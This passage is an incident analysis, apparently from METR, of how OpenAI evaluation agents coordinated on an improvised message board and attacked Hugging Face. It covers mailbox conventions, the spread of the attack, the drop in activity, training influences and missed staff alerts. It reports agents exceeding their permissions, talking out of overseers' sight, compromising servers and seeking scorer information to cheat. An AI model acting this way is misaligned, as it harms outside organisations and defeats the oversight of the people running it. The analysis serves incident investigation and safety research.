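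- **Attacking Hugging Face.** The coordinator was at most a minor cause. The search that led to the attack apparently began with the founder, and other agents directed most of the attack itself.

The founder, one step back in the chain of causes, is probably not responsible for everything on the board. Other agents had been using a different board for about five hours, and the founder didn't know about it. Without the founder, agents would probably still have found a way to communicate, though perhaps fewer of them would have joined.

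Replaying agents' decisions with and without an assignment would show the assignment's immediate effect. Measuring the coordinator's total effect would require running several isolated copies of the whole board, some with the coordinator and some without. A third group of copies should replace the coordinator with another agent that has the same notes and the same size budget. If the board developed in much the same way with the replacement, the role would have mattered more than the agent that filled it.

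### A convention that agents invented twice

Some agents set up mailboxes, which were separate places on the board where others could leave them messages. The first clear example dates from 21:13 on 9 July. Its owner announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent set one up and told others how to post in it. METR believes the second agent had the idea independently.

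The evidence for this is fairly good. The second agent wrote that mailboxes were not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one, which is stronger evidence than if it had just not mentioned a source. An agent that copies an idea often copies its name too, but the second agent called its creation an "inbox" where the first had written "mailbox".

Copying is much clearer in a later case. About eight hours after the second agent created its inbox, a third agent created one. About seven minutes later, a fourth agent inspected the third agent's inbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention", and made its own with the same kind of name. It is uncertain whether the third agent had copied the second or had also invented the inbox independently.

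The two inventors had a shared cause. Each complained that the main list of messages had become too long, and the first gave its size as 14 megabytes. They presumably also had similar habits, since nearly all the agents ran on one model. But hundreds of other agents had made the list that long, and so had influenced the inventors through the number of their posts, much as Arthur's bar-goers affect one another only through attendance.

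To check whether the second invention was independent, an investigator should first search the agent's trajectory for the earlier announcement. If it is there, rerunning the agent with and without it would show whether it mattered. A broader experiment would show fresh agents a crowded board, with or without an existing mailbox. Suppose 4 per cent of agents create a mailbox when they can't see one, and 40 per cent do when they can. The chance that at least one of 50 agents would create a mailbox without seeing one is then 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87 per cent, so mailboxes would very likely have appeared without either inventor. But at least 90 per cent of the agents that made a mailbox after seeing one would not have done so otherwise.

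### Why nearly every agent joined the attack

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain information from Hugging Face that it wasn't supposed to have, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. Participation in the attack soon rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent. The second figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If the first figure applies to them too, about 370 of them joined in less than a day.

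This looks like contagion, but these agents had a great deal in common. Most ran on the same model, with similar instructions and the same mistaken belief about the scorer. Many also had impossible tasks. OpenAI, in its own technical report on the incident, says that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, although they are only 22 per cent of the whole set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

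(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The figures come from OpenAI alone, and METR didn't check them. The share of tasks that no model had solved, 22 per cent, may also be lower than the share that are impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved in the intended way. Both figures could be right if some models got credit for impossible tasks by cheating.

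The factor of 47 is strong evidence that hard tasks helped bring agents to the board. It is much weaker evidence about why agents on the board then attacked. Since nearly all the tasks discussed there were unsolved, there may be too few agents with solvable tasks for a useful comparison. The 533 agents were also a selected group, because they had all found the board and been active there for hours. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them.

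The timing is better evidence of influence. The agents' model and tasks were the same on 10 July, when most agents weren't attacking anybody, so these can't explain the sudden change by themselves. Something new must have reached the agents on 11 July, and the posts about the discovery are the obvious candidate. Another explanation would need a different event that affected hundreds of agents at about the same time. METR reports two large waves of resets late on 10 July and early on 11 July, and some agents hoped that the attack would help them control such resets. But a reset alone wouldn't easily explain why so many agents targeted the same company.

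The agents' reasoning suggests that shared aims and the posts worked together. An AI analyst labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
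| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The other agents may have mattered more than the first and last rows suggest. An agent may have wanted information about the scorer all along but attacked only after a post suggested where to find it. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it". The researchers also had no time to check these labels closely.

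"Contagion" could mean that the agents responded to useful information, which would have had the same effect in an unsigned file, or that they joined because they saw so many others joining. An experiment on an imitation of the company's systems could separate the two. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it accounted for the whole effect.

| What agents with impossible tasks receive | They would have tried it anyway | Information spread | Example spread |
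|---|---|---|---|
| No news of the discovery | Many attack | Few attack | Few attack |
| The discovery, in an unsigned file | Many attack | Many attack | Few attack |
| The discovery, on a board where others are joining | Many attack | Many attack | Many attack |

Running the same three conditions with solvable tasks would show whether impossible tasks were necessary. The third condition would need many separate boards.

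OpenAI has done two things that come closer to an experiment. During the evaluation, it gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to take part in the board. If it set these amounts without regard to the task, the extra reasoning probably caused the difference, though perhaps only by giving agents more time to find the board. After the incident, OpenAI tested models with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In this preliminary test, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold, so the models' willingness to attack was not fixed. But OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the test can't separate their effects, and it doesn't show what effect the board had.

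### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity directed at Hugging Face then dropped sharply. METR attributes the drop to the agents' disappearance combined with a lack of useful results about the scorer. It doesn't know why so many agents stopped, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down.

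An investigator could start by separating the number of agents from how much each one posted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 agents each posted 10 messages an hour before the stop and 200 each posted 6 afterwards. Traffic would have fallen by 4,800 messages an hour, from 6,000 to 1,200.

- If only the number of agents had fallen, traffic would have dropped by 4,000.
- If only the rate per agent had fallen, it would have dropped by 2,400.

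These add up to 6,400, which is more than the real drop, because an agent that has stopped can't also slow down. The Shapley values would be 3,200 for the number of agents and 1,600 for the rate.

Even then, the 1,600 may not be due to disappointing results, because the calculation doesn't show why the remaining agents slowed down. They may have posted less because their coordinators had gone and nobody was answering them. In that case, the stop caused the whole drop, partly through how the remaining agents responded to it.

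METR reports that most other projects on the board were also much less active on 12 and 13 July. The loss of so many agents would explain that, but poor results from Hugging Face wouldn't obviously do so. On 13 July, though, many of the remaining agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. The stop may therefore explain most of the fall in overall activity, while poor results may help to explain why the remaining agents lost interest in Hugging Face in particular.

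The best place to look next would be OpenAI's own computing logs, which might show what stopped the agents. If an outside process shut down whole batches regardless of what the agents were doing, the stop was close to a natural experiment, and the investigator could compare projects that lost their coordinators with projects that kept theirs. But some agents had apparently crashed their own runs with earlier experiments. If something the agents did caused this stop too, the comparison would be less trustworthy, because the agents on the riskiest projects might have been the most likely to disappear. The investigator should also look for posts by the missing agents after 01:30, in case only their trajectories ended then.

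Fully separating the two explanations would require replaying the board from just before the stop. Some copies would continue with every agent running, some would lose the same agents as in July, and some would lose only the coordinators. In half of each group, experimenters would arrange for the attack to produce a useful discovery about the scorer. Nobody can run this experiment on the original agents without the research model.

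### Training and human decisions

In an earlier post, METR had set out what an independent investigation of such an incident could examine, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI left out all three, along with OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out how few days the outside researchers were asked to study.

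According to OpenAI's report, the research model had learned in training to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI's shorter summary says that a message board emerged while it was training several research models in May and June, and that one of those models later drove the attack. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. It concludes that training had rewarded such communication and probably made the model more likely to think of using a board.

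OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it would explain why agents understood the July board so quickly. But a rise during training could have several causes, including growing ability. To test the explanation, someone would have to train a copy of the model in the same way, but without any chance to reach other agents through shared servers, and then see how often the copy started or joined a board. Only OpenAI could run this test, and it would be very expensive.

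People also made decisions that may have been but-for causes. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another board, and those on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI found a serious compromise of the shared server on 5 July, rebuilt it, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Its report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the report says "could" rather than "should", and argues that a company can't dismiss models messaging one another.

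The choice between those words is about blame. Whether staff could have prevented the attack depends on what they would have done instead. Ending only the June run might not have prevented an attack by agents that OpenAI launched in July. Pausing all such evaluations until agents could no longer reach a shared server probably would have. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the people who received the June alert found the board and let the agents carry on.
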